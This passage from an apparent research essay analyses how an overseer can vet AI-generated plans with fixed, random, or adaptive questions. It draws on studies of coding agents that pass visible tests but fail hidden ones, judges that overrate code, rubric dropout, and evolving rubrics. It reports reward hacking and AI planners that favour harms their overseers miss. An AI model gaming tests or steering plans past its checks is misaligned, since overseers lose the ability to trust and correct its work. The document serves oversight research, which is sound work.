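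Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features separately and never made them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts could not share information within a single query. Connecting them would have taken extra work without improving the visible test score.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases got worse in several settings. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points. More capable models had smaller gaps, though none eliminated them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests help when an agent can do the work but has no incentive to, and may not help when the work is too hard for it.

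They call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without hacking, for instance because its author made an ordinary mistake. Hidden tests can also be incomplete, a limitation that *EvilGenie* (2025) discusses. Whether a fault came from a trick or a mistake matters for predicting what more search will do, because ordinary mistakes become more common only if they help a program score. It may not matter to an overseer who is about to approve the program.

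Security faults are closer to the harms an overseer would worry about. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test, including security tests, failed hidden tests. One program for checking web addresses passed all its visible tests but mishandled several kinds of disguised address. In another setting, all 55 programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so the system made no revisions, but five failed the hidden tests. Allowing more revisions would not have helped, because no visible test had failed.

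Letting the agent write the questions does not solve this either. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages and tested their own work. Stages that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. The agents had no fixed set of tests to overfit, but they seem to have tested for what they had already thought of.

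### When the check covers the whole goal

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) ran the same search with two different checks. The comparison helps show whether heavy search is harmful in itself, as the hidden-test results might suggest. The task was to find a short program, built from six arithmetic operations, that turned eight given inputs into the right outputs. A program's true score was the share of the eight it got right.

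One check ran each program and counted. The other was a statistical model, trained on 1,000 random examples, that predicted the score from the program's length and which operations it contained. Randomly chosen programs scored 0.08 on average. When the first check was used to pick the best of N programs, the true score rose steadily, reaching 0.83 at N = 2,048. With the statistical model, the true score peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.10, even as the predicted score kept rising.

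Success was defined as passing the check that ran the programs, so the check could not miss a fault, and more search only helped. Honest answers to a fixed set of questions are as truthful as this check but cover less, and GenProg's patches show how much coverage matters. The learned check failed for a different reason. It gave wrong answers about the programs it favored, so its collapse is evidence about unreliable judges more than about missing questions.

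In a larger version of the task, with about ten billion possible programs, the weak learned check leveled off at around 0.19 instead of collapsing, and a stronger one kept improving up to N = 4,096. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted a collapse in this version and reported that their prediction was wrong.

They also tested language models that judged real code without running it. On one set of problems, as N rose from 2 to 32, the score of the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of the best available programs' score. The stronger judge's choices showed no significant decline.

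A final comparison suggests that a planner may not have to intend harm for a judge to overrate its work. Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write code that would fool the weaker judge, but most of this code worked, and the judge rated it 0.21 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. From 32 ordinary attempts at each problem, they then picked the one that the judge overrated most. The judge overrated these programs by 0.53 on average. Picking them required the true results, so a search guided by the judge alone would not always find them, but the model had written them without being asked to fool the judge.

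## Drawing questions at random

The rubrics and tests in these experiments stayed the same while models trained or searched against them. An overseer could instead write a large pool of questions and draw a few at random for each plan. Drawing the questions after the planner has settled on a plan helps much more than drawing them before.

### The order of moves

Suppose a share ε of the questions in the pool would get an unacceptable answer for a given plan. (This ε differs from the one in the earlier formula for P(N), which was the share of plans with unasked harms.) A random question misses the problem with probability 1 − ε, so the plan passes n independent random questions with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).

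If the overseer looks at only one plan, and that plan fails a fraction ε of the pool, its chance of passing n randomly drawn questions is at most δ whenever ε is at least ln(1/δ)/n. For example, a plan that fails more than 4.6% of the pool has at most a 1% chance of passing 100 questions.

Now suppose that the overseer draws the 100 questions first, and the planner then looks through N plans for one that passes. The chance that at least one bad plan passes is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most N e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, any plan that passes has

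ε ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n.

With a million plans, the limit rises from 4.6% to 18.4%. The overseer would need 400 questions to bring it back down.

This is a simple case of a theorem from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). Suppose a procedure takes random data and returns one of N possible results, and each result, if fixed in advance, would be misleading with probability at most β. Then the returned result is misleading with probability at most Nβ. Here the random data are the questions and the results are the plans. The theorem holds no matter how the planner uses the questions to choose a plan.

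N enters only through its logarithm, which stays fairly small even for a very large search. But N counts every plan the planner could have ended up with. If the planner reads the questions and writes a plan to suit them, that includes every plan it can express. For plans 1,000 bits long, ln N is then 693, and 100 questions guarantee nothing.

The ln N term disappears if the overseer uses *fresh questions*, which are drawn after the plan is fixed, because the planner cannot have selected the plan to pass them. For example, suppose each of a million plans fails an independent random 10% of the question pool. About 27 of them would pass any 100 questions drawn in advance, so the planner can almost certainly find one to propose. If the overseer then draws 100 fresh questions, that plan has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing.

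These figures give the chance that a bad plan passes, which can be much lower than the chance that a passing plan is bad. If 99 of every 100 proposals are bad, each bad one has a 1% chance of passing, and good ones always pass, about half of the plans that pass are bad.

If the overseer can put the whole pool of questions to an honest reporter every time, that is better than drawing a sample. Random draws are useful when there are too many questions, perhaps because a person has to read the answers, or when developers want to keep some questions out of training so that the planner has never optimized against them.

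### Predictable verifiers

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, has a matching fact. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, who tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

If the verifier chooses its questions by a fixed rule, the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as a written proof for the verifier to check. The conversation therefore adds nothing, and interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier cover only the problems in NP. With random questions, they cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, as Adi Shamir proved in 1990. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than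 NP.

In a standard example of why randomness matters, a prover claims that two networks are wired differently. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one, shuffles the labels on its nodes, and asks the prover which network it was. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they have the same wiring, the prover can only guess, and will guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. A prover that could predict the coin would be right all 20 times, whether or not the claim was true.

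The planner in the vetting loop chooses the plan that the answers describe, though it doesn't answer the questions itself. If it can predict the questions, it can prepare a plan with good answers to all of them.

### When to announce the questions

Economists have studied the same choice for exams and policing, and they do not always favor surprise. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares testing students to deterring drivers from speeding.

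Suppose the police can watch 10 of 100 roads, and a driver gains 1 unit by speeding on any road. If the police announce where they will be, the driver slows down on those 10 roads and speeds on the other 90. If they keep the locations secret and the fine is 20 units, speeding on any road costs the driver 2 units on average, so the driver obeys the limit everywhere. But if the fine is only 5 units, the average cost is half a unit, so the driver speeds on all 100 roads. The police would then do better to announce their locations, which would keep 10 roads safe.

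Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. For students who find learning difficult, announcing exactly what the test requires is better because it concentrates the incentive.

The more questions an overseer draws at random, the less likely a harmful plan is to pass. Suppose 5% of the pool would expose a certain harm, and the planner multiplies each plan's value by its chance of approval. With 50 random questions, a plan with this harm passes 8% of the time, so the planner would prefer it to a safe plan only if it were about 13 times as valuable. With 5 questions, it passes 77% of the time and needs to be only about 1.3 times as valuable. An overseer who can ask only a few questions should probably ask about the most serious harms every time, even if the planner knows this. An overseer who can ask more can ask about deaths for every plan and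 draw the remaining questions at random.

*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that the best police strategy for minimizing crime can include occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance. An overseer could similarly ask a great many questions about a few plans. This makes sense only as a deterrent, because spreading the same questions over more plans catches more harmful ones. If 5% of the questions in the pool would expose a harm, asking 10 questions about each of ten harmful plans catches about four of them, while asking 100 questions about one plan and none about the others catches about one.

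Nothing deters a planner that only searches, because when the overseer rejects one plan, the planner moves on to the next. A planner can be deterred only if it takes the chance of rejection into account, either because it reasons about the overseer or because training has rewarded it only for approved plans.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for keeping criteria secret back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they could not tell which part the exam would cover. The paper also describes how law schools tried to rise in a published ranking whose criteria were public. They cut their full-time enrollment to raise median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures.

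The model extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's. A worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants balanced effort. If pay follows a known linear formula, the employer cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by letting them choose from a menu of contracts. Under the secret scheme, the employer commits to picking one of two formulas at random after the worker has divided their effort.

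For example, suppose one task will pay 3 per hour and the other 1, and a coin flip decides which. A worker with ten hours earns either 30 or 10 by spending them all on one task, or a certain 20 by splitting them evenly. Both choices average 20, so a worker who dislikes risk will split the time evenly unless one task is much easier than the other.

Ederer and colleagues prove that some announced scheme is better than the secret one if the worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak for the secret scheme to produce effort on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. Secrecy makes the worker's pay riskier, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. Secrecy is better when the worker's private preference between the tasks is slight, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures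 performance with little error.

An AI planner may not meet the condition about risk, because standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward and gives the planner no particular reason to avoid a gamble. If the score is a sum of points, leaving out criteria at random doesn't change which plan has the highest average score. With pass/fail questions, however, the chance of approval is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls with each additional question in the pool that the plan would fail. Even a planner that maximizes only average reward then has a reason to satisfy more of the pool.

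### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) dropped a random share of each prompt's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and rewarded the model for meeting the rest. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same criteria so that the scores remained comparable.

The experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science prompts, whose rubrics averaged almost 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to separate test prompts on their full rubrics. Sonnet 4.6 was not used for training because it cost 20 times as much.

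Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores for steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
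|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Every dropout average is at least as high as the corresponding average without dropout. The best scores during training hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the decline that followed, without stopping it. In science, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

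Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, and reported further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. An overseer's pool would have the same problem, because a hundred rewordings of one question would add no coverage and would make every other question less likely to be drawn.

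Almost every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the medium-sized model in medicine. Its first run with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2, three points above the run without dropout, but a second run averaged 23.1, which is no gain. Differences of two or three points may therefore be noise, though the largest model's gains of six to seven points in science are harder to dismiss.

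It isn't clear why dropout helps. Before the training algorithm rescales the rewards, leaving out criteria at random shrinks the expected difference between two responses' rewards without changing which is higher, just as it does for a risk-neutral planner. Yang and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that the benefit comes from noise. A response that is ahead on a single criterion loses its lead at the steps where that criterion is dropped, while a response that is ahead on many criteria keeps most of its lead.

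Dropout cannot reward a quality that the rubric never mentions. The stronger judge also scored against rubrics, so it would have missed any fault those rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues found faults of this kind by having a panel judge without a rubric.

### Resubmitting rejected plans

Drawing fresh questions for each plan protects less well if the planner can resubmit rejected plans. Suppose 5% of the questions in the pool would expose a particular harm and the overseer draws 50 at random. The draw catches 92% of plans with this harm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the planner then submits an equivalent plan and the overseer draws 50 new questions, the harm has another 8% chance of getting through. Over 20 such submissions, the chance that at least one passes is about 80% (1 − 0.923²⁰).

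In effect, the number of submissions now takes the place of N. To keep the total risk at 8% over 20 submissions, the overseer would need about 109 questions per submission instead of 50.

Redrawing the questions is the wrong response when the planner submits an exact equivalent of an earlier plan. If the overseer keeps the original 50 questions, a plan with the same harm fails the same questions however often the planner submits it, and the total risk stays at 8%. But the planner can also change the plan until it gets past those questions, learning something about them from each verdict. An overseer can ask both the old questions and some new ones, though the list then keeps growing.

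### What the verdicts reveal

Statisticians have a similar problem with a *holdout*, data they set aside to check conclusions drawn from the rest. Each check reveals a little about the holdout, and later analyses can come to fit patterns that appear in it only by chance.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes, and gave each example one of two labels at random. No classifier could be expected to label new examples correctly more than half the time. They then simulated an analyst who kept only attributes correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 that looked strongest in the training data. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. The analyst had used the holdout only to confirm or reject individual attributes, but had done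 so thousands of times.

The theorem about N possible results also limits how much such verdicts can reveal. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can form about a million different records (2²⁰), and each record could lead the planner to a different next plan. If the overseer keeps asking the same 100 questions, the limit on ε for that next plan is 18.5%, almost the same as after an open search through a million plans. Explaining each rejection is much worse. If the overseer names the first question the plan failed, there are 101 possible replies each time, and after 20 replies the limit is 97%.

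A planner that stops as soon as one plan passes learns much less. Its earlier verdicts were all rejections, so only one record was possible at each stage. Its 20 submissions therefore count as only 20 plans, and the limit is 7.6%. The planner learns more from verdicts when it keeps submitting plans after some have passed and others have failed, as it would over months of use or during training. Even bare verdicts may do harm in practice, since keeping the generated tests secret helped little in Ahmed and colleagues' coding experiment.

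Dwork and colleagues proposed two ways to reuse a holdout safely. One, SparseValidate, gives yes-or-no verdicts but stops after a set number of failures. If at most two of 20 verdicts can be rejections, there are 211 possible sequences of verdicts instead of about a million, and the limit on ε for the next plan is about 10%.

The other, Thresholdout, compares an analyst's result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it confirms the training figure. If they don't, it gives the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false 63%, and when some attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. Thresholdout can check an enormous number of results as long as few of them overfit. But according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of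 bad hypotheses it can handle is only about the square of the holdout's size. A planner that searches for plans that pass will produce bad ones, deliberately or not, and could use up the budget quickly.

An overseer could copy the idea by adding noise to the verdicts, so that a borderline plan only sometimes passes. That may be acceptable for small faults, but not if the one bad answer is that the guard will die.

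### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end, and warns that reusing it invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. Machine-learning researchers have broken this rule for years, with surprisingly little damage. Thousands of people compare models on the same public test sets and keep whatever scores best.

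*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where contestants submit predictions repeatedly. Kaggle scores each submission on a public part of the test data during the competition, then decides the winner on a private part. If contestants had overfit to the public part, their private scores would have been worse than their public ones.

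In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, private scores rose almost in step with public ones. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the differences were usually small, around one percentage point in the two clearest cases among the largest competitions. The outliers had obvious defects. One had a public test set of 90 examples, another drew all its data from seven people, and in a third the public and private parts weren't comparable random samples.

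More recent studies have found similar results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models in groups of 30 that shared a design but had different random settings. They picked the best model in each group using either separate validation data or the test data. Choosing on the test data raised average scores by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. When they tuned every model this way, the rankings barely changed and the best model was always the same. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches it examined.

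These results are good evidence that a set of questions can survive repeated use, but they apply only partly to an overseer's battery, mainly because of its size. The most popular of the accuracy competitions had 35,247 submissions and a public test set of 249,344 examples. If contestants had prepared all those submissions without seeing any scores, we could be 99% confident that no public score overstated a submission's accuracy by more than about half a percentage point. With 100 examples, the limit would be about 27 points. A battery of 100 questions is much closer in size to the outlier with 90 examples than to a typical competition.

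The amount of optimization pressure also differs. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes between testing many models at once, which is harmless with ten thousand or more examples, and designing each model after seeing how the last one did. Fregonara and colleagues, whose experiment used settings that did not depend on earlier results, call random search a "weak adaptive querier". They also cite work by Koleiev and colleagues (2026) in which a model deliberately tuned on the test data reached the top ranks of a set of public leaderboards. Planners that train against verdicts are closer to that model than to an ordinary Kaggle contestant.

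Still, the competitions support random drawing in one respect. Kaggle splits its test data at random, so doing well on the public part requires much the same abilities as doing well on the private part. A fixed battery isn't a random sample of the questions that could be asked, so doing well on it doesn't imply doing well on the questions nobody wrote. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument gives a reason to expect plans to do worst on those unwritten questions.

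### Harms that few questions expose

If no question in the pool exposes a harm, no draw from the pool will find it. In the formula, ε is then zero, and the plan is certain to pass whatever the value of n. Random drawing lets the overseer use a pool much larger than any one battery, but it doesn't improve the questions in the pool.

Random questions are unlikely to expose a harm that very few questions in the pool would reveal. If one question in 10,000 would reveal it, 50 random questions find it 0.5% of the time, and the overseer would need about 23,000 questions for a 90% chance. These odds don't depend on how serious the harm is. A plan that would kill everyone in the building may fail only one question in 10,000, which makes it much harder to catch than a merely noisy and inconvenient plan that fails 4% of the pool.

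The overseer can draw questions about grave harms more often, but only after recognizing which questions those are, and then it is simpler to ask them every time. That leaves the grave harms that only an obscure question would reveal. In the network example, the verifier's challenges are designed so that a false claim has only a 50% chance of surviving each one. A pool of questions about plans offers no such guarantee, and a planner that repeatedly faces random draws will come to favor the plans whose harms the fewest questions reveal.

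## Questions that change with the plan

A question that rarely matters can be an obvious one to ask about a particular plan. Anyone who reads a plan to pump the air out of a vault is likely to ask whether a guard can leave before the pumps start. Few plans depend on the answer, so a random draw from a large pool will rarely include that question. An overseer can adapt the questions in three ways: by following up on earlier answers, by writing questions for the plan at hand, or by revising the question set after something goes wrong.

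### Three kinds of adaptation

*Follow-up questions* depend on the answers so far. The overseer takes a finished plan, asks an opening question, and uses each answer to choose the next question. At the end, the overseer has a verdict and a record of one line of questioning. With 20 yes-or-no questions per plan, a rule for choosing follow-ups can include over a million different questions (2²⁰ − 1), although the overseer asks only 20 of them about any one plan. The method fails when no early answer gives the overseer a reason to ask about the problem. Suppose the overseer asks who is in the vault only after hearing that the pumps will run. If the plan releases nitrogen from a cylinder instead, the overseer never asks about the guard.

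To write *plan-specific questions*, a person or a model reads the plan and a description of the task, lists the people, equipment and resources the plan affects, and writes questions about them for the reporter. This produces a list of questions and a verdict for that plan alone. An overseer whose fixed questions didn't cover weapons might well think of bombs on seeing Wentworth's design for a garage fusion generator. But the questioner can only ask about what it notices, and a model trained on the same data as the planner may overlook the same dangers.

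*Battery revision* starts from a plan that passed but turned out to be harmful, either in use or in a test. The overseer works out what the questions missed, adds or rewords a question, and checks that the new battery rejects the bad plan and still passes good ones. The new battery then applies to every later plan. Revision doesn't help the people the first plan harmed, and it requires somebody to notice the harm. It can also open new gaps, as when the organizers' rule changes in Eurisko's naval wargame introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new trick was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

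### Why an adaptive test can still be a fixed test

If the overseer chooses questions by a deterministic rule, the plan determines the first question, the plan and the first answer determine the second, and so on until the verdict. The rule therefore fixes which plans pass before the planner starts searching. The questions can vary from plan to plan, but the whole procedure is still one fixed test, only larger than a list of questions. Interactive proofs have the same weakness when the prover can predict the verifier's questions.

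This matters even if the planner doesn't understand the rule. If the verdict filters a search, the formula for P(N) still applies, with a smaller ε. In the earlier worked example, the winning plan out of a million was harmful 99.9% of the time. If adaptive questions catch 99% of those harms, the figure falls to about 29%, but a search ten times as long raises it to about 65%.

The problem is worse if the planner can model the rule for choosing questions, because it can then test plans privately as often as it likes and submit only one that passes. The overseer sees only that plan, chooses questions after reading it, and may believe they are new even though the planner has predicted every one.

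Randomness that the planner cannot foresee removes some of this advantage. Suppose a questioner can think of 40 questions about a plan but has time for only ten, and four of the 40 would reveal a harm. If the questioner always asks the ten that look most important, the planner can pick a plan whose four revealing questions rank lower, and the harm gets through. If the questioner instead draws ten of the 40 at random after the planner has fixed the plan, they have about a 70% chance of catching the harm. Random draws do much better when someone has first written questions for the plan. Ten random questions from a general pool in which one question in 10,000 reveals the harm would catch it about 0.1% of the time.

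Adapting the questions to the plan also helps if the overseer can see what the plan gains by doing harm. Search favors a harm that no question covers only when the harm raises the plan's score, so the overseer can look for the source of a high score. If the winning plan protects the diamond slightly better than the other plans, the overseer can ask whether it would work as well with the air left in the room, and then who will be in the room. The overseer could also save most of the questions for the highest-scoring plans, which in the worked example are the most likely to be harmful. Looking for the source of a high score misses harms that bring no advantage, but search doesn't favor those. A more serious problem is that a plan's advantage may come from something the overseer cannot follow, such as the work of a smarter AI that the plan builds.

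### Re-aiming the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which a changing target provably works. In their recommendation system example, optimizing only revenue and engagement quality lowered total value from 18 to 14.1. They consider two remedies and then combine them.

One remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its current level. The designers score the mentioned attributes on the assumption that the others stay fixed, and because they do, the score equals true value (Proposition 2). Starting from (2, 4, 4, 8), in the order revenue, quality, diversity and well-being, the system can only trade revenue against quality. It ends at (3.16, 3.16, 4, 8), worth 18.3. The gain is small, but optimizing can no longer reduce true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a system leave alone a large and unknown set of attributes. An overseer with a complete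 list of them could have asked about them instead.

The other remedy is to keep changing which attributes the score includes. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the attribute at the lowest level has the highest sensitivity. Revenue, at 2, has a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.125 for both quality and diversity and 0.0625 for well-being.

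Theorem 3 covers a score built from the most sensitive attributes. Close enough to the current state, any change that raises this score also raises true value, as long as the system is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from an unmentioned attribute only to improve a mentioned one. For example, raising revenue from 2 to 2.1 uses 0.41 of the total of 100. Taking this from well-being lowers well-being from 8 to 7.97, and even taking it all from quality lowers quality only from 4 to 3.95, so true value rises either way. But if nobody ever changes the score, revenue climbs to 10, everything else falls to zero, and the final state is worth only 10.

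The designers therefore have to update the score before the system can leave the region where the guarantee holds (Proposition 4). They can keep updating it until the most sensitive attribute left out of the score matters as much as the ones in it. In the example, this happens when revenue matters as much as quality and diversity. The system also must not interfere with the updates.

Combining the remedies works best. In each round, the designers mention only the most and least sensitive attributes (the lowest and the highest in the example) and hold the rest fixed.

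| Round | Attributes traded | Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2, 4, 4, 8 | 18 |
| 1 | Revenue and well-being | 5.83, 4, 4, 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 2 | Quality and revenue | 5, 5, 4, 5.83 | 19.83 |
| 3 | Diversity and well-being | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

The system reaches the best possible state even though the score never involves more than two attributes at a time. The method provably converges to the best state in general (Proposition 5), assuming roughly that each attribute brings diminishing returns and does not get easier to increase as it grows.

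Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the system may waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3). The system could raise a mentioned attribute by a tiny amount while destroying a large amount of an unmentioned one. However briefly it runs, some rate of waste would make true value fall.

The planner in the vetting loop looks more like the wasteful system than the efficient one. It ranks plans only by score, so nothing makes it avoid pointless harm. It also proposes complete plans, and some, such as publishing a fusion design, cannot be done in small steps with pauses to reconsider.

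The model also assumes that the designers see the whole state at every update and know how much each attribute matters. They are limited only in how many attributes they can put in the score. This fits an overseer who recognizes every harm but cannot write them all down. An overseer who has never thought about community well-being would not know to pair it with revenue.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

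An AI might be able to supply some of this missing knowledge by generalizing from past corrections. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one, so they add rules for blue vases, red vases and so on. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. But the robot could work out what these rules have in common and conclude that it should not break any vases. With enough varied examples, it might infer restrictions that nobody had written, such as a ban on imprisoning small children.

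One objection is that the vase example underestimates the people writing the patches. A child whose grandfather scolds them for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking other vases is fine. Even with today's much simpler systems, developers often know enough to write a fairly general patch. The objection is reasonable, and the overseer in the vetting loop also has a reporter that understands words like "fragile". But the reporter helps less with harms that are hard to put into words or that the overseer has never encountered.

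A more hopeful argument is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. However, simplicity can also favor the wrong rule. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from button presses, which would encourage it to seize the button. The overseer's patches have a similar problem because each one responds to a harm that somebody noticed, so "avoid harms that the overseer notices" fits them all as well as "avoid harm" does. An AI that learns the first rule from its patches will favor plans whose harms go unnoticed, as a fixed battery already encourages it to do.

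Even if the AI learns nearly the right rule, that rule becomes another fixed test once learning stops. A planner that searches against it will favor plans to which the rule generalizes badly.

### Rubrics that change during training

Most experiments with changing questions revise a model's scoring criteria, or rubric, while it trains. One reason, given in *EvoRS* (2026), is that fixed criteria can miss new kinds of response that emerge during training. Fixed criteria also stop distinguishing between responses once a model meets most of the criteria. The system in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains both the model and the rubric writer, and coordinates their training according to how much information the reward still carries.

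Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, added new criteria at every training step. For each prompt, they collected eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, listed differences that the existing rubric did not cover and turned them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, they added about eight of these to the human-written rubric. One new criterion was to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", a fault similar to the one Mahmoud and colleagues found in models trained on fixed rubrics.

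They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts. The table compares the results with several alternatives. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's.

| Training criteria | Score on human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
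| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With a general checklist added | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria from pairs, compared with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The changing criteria scored highest in three of the four columns. In the fourth, a version that compared responses with the original model's scored highest, at 31.5. However, the AlpacaEval gain over human-written criteria shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 when scores are adjusted for length. Criteria drawn from single responses by the original model, which do not change as the model trains, came within 0.3 points of the changing criteria on the human-written rubrics, so much of the improvement there may come from having more criteria rather than from updating them.

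Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that an incomplete rubric can cause in a single training step. The update the model receives differs from the one it should receive by an amount at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria tightens this bound, though the researchers do not claim to recover all of them.

Their method can miss a harm that no question covers yet if both responses cause it. The instructions require o3-mini to take every new criterion from one of the two responses, and it looks for differences between them. If both responses have the same fault, the comparison gives no reason to write a criterion about it. This would happen with a planner that has already settled on plans that suffocate the guard, because the guard would die in both responses.

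Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, went further and trained the writer of the grading questions along with the model being graded. The rubric writer earned reward for criteria that separated the model's responses, covered different qualities, agreed with expert rubrics and helped the model improve its answers. On difficult medical questions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 15.8 after training on fixed expert rubrics and 20.8 after training on the evolving ones. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 20.5 and 23.0. But their rerun of the method from Rezaei and colleagues scored only 5.9 with the smaller model, far below fixed rubrics, and 20.2 with the larger one. They ran each experiment once, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

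Part of the benefit did not come from adaptation, since rubrics from an untrained writer also beat the fixed expert rubrics, though by less. When Ding and colleagues trained the writer without the expert rubrics, the smaller model still reached 18.9 on the difficult medical questions, but its score on a different set of medical questions fell to 11.3, from 15.1 before any training. They warn that a writer and a model built from the same base may amplify each other's biases. Shan and Shao list similar risks for self-evolving rubrics, including feedback loops and criteria that drift from their original purpose.

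### Clearer criteria without new ones

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revised criteria without adding new requirements, because judges were giving credit for missing content. When Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from 1,000 responses, GPT-4o-mini still gave 82% of the credit it had given before, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 70%. An honest reporter would not make this mistake, so what their method does between stages of training is more relevant here.

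At the end of each stage, a program gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average, changing any weight by at most about a fifth. This loosely resembles changing the score to focus on the most sensitive attributes. A language model also proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a rewording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on separate responses and a reviewer confirms that the requirement is unchanged.

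Across three models, MetaRubric beat standard training with a fixed judge by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions. It beat the best of the other training algorithms by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. On difficult medical conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 with MetaRubric and 13.3 with one of those algorithms. MetaRubric had the highest score in 19 of 21 comparisons, with one training run per setting.

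Turning off the changes to wording and weights lowered scores by 3.2 points on the medical conversations and 4.4 points on a test with dental X-rays. Fan and Yoon then trained a new model using only the final rubric, which they kept fixed.

| Training method | Medical conversations | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Standard training, fixed judge | 10.6 | 23.2 |
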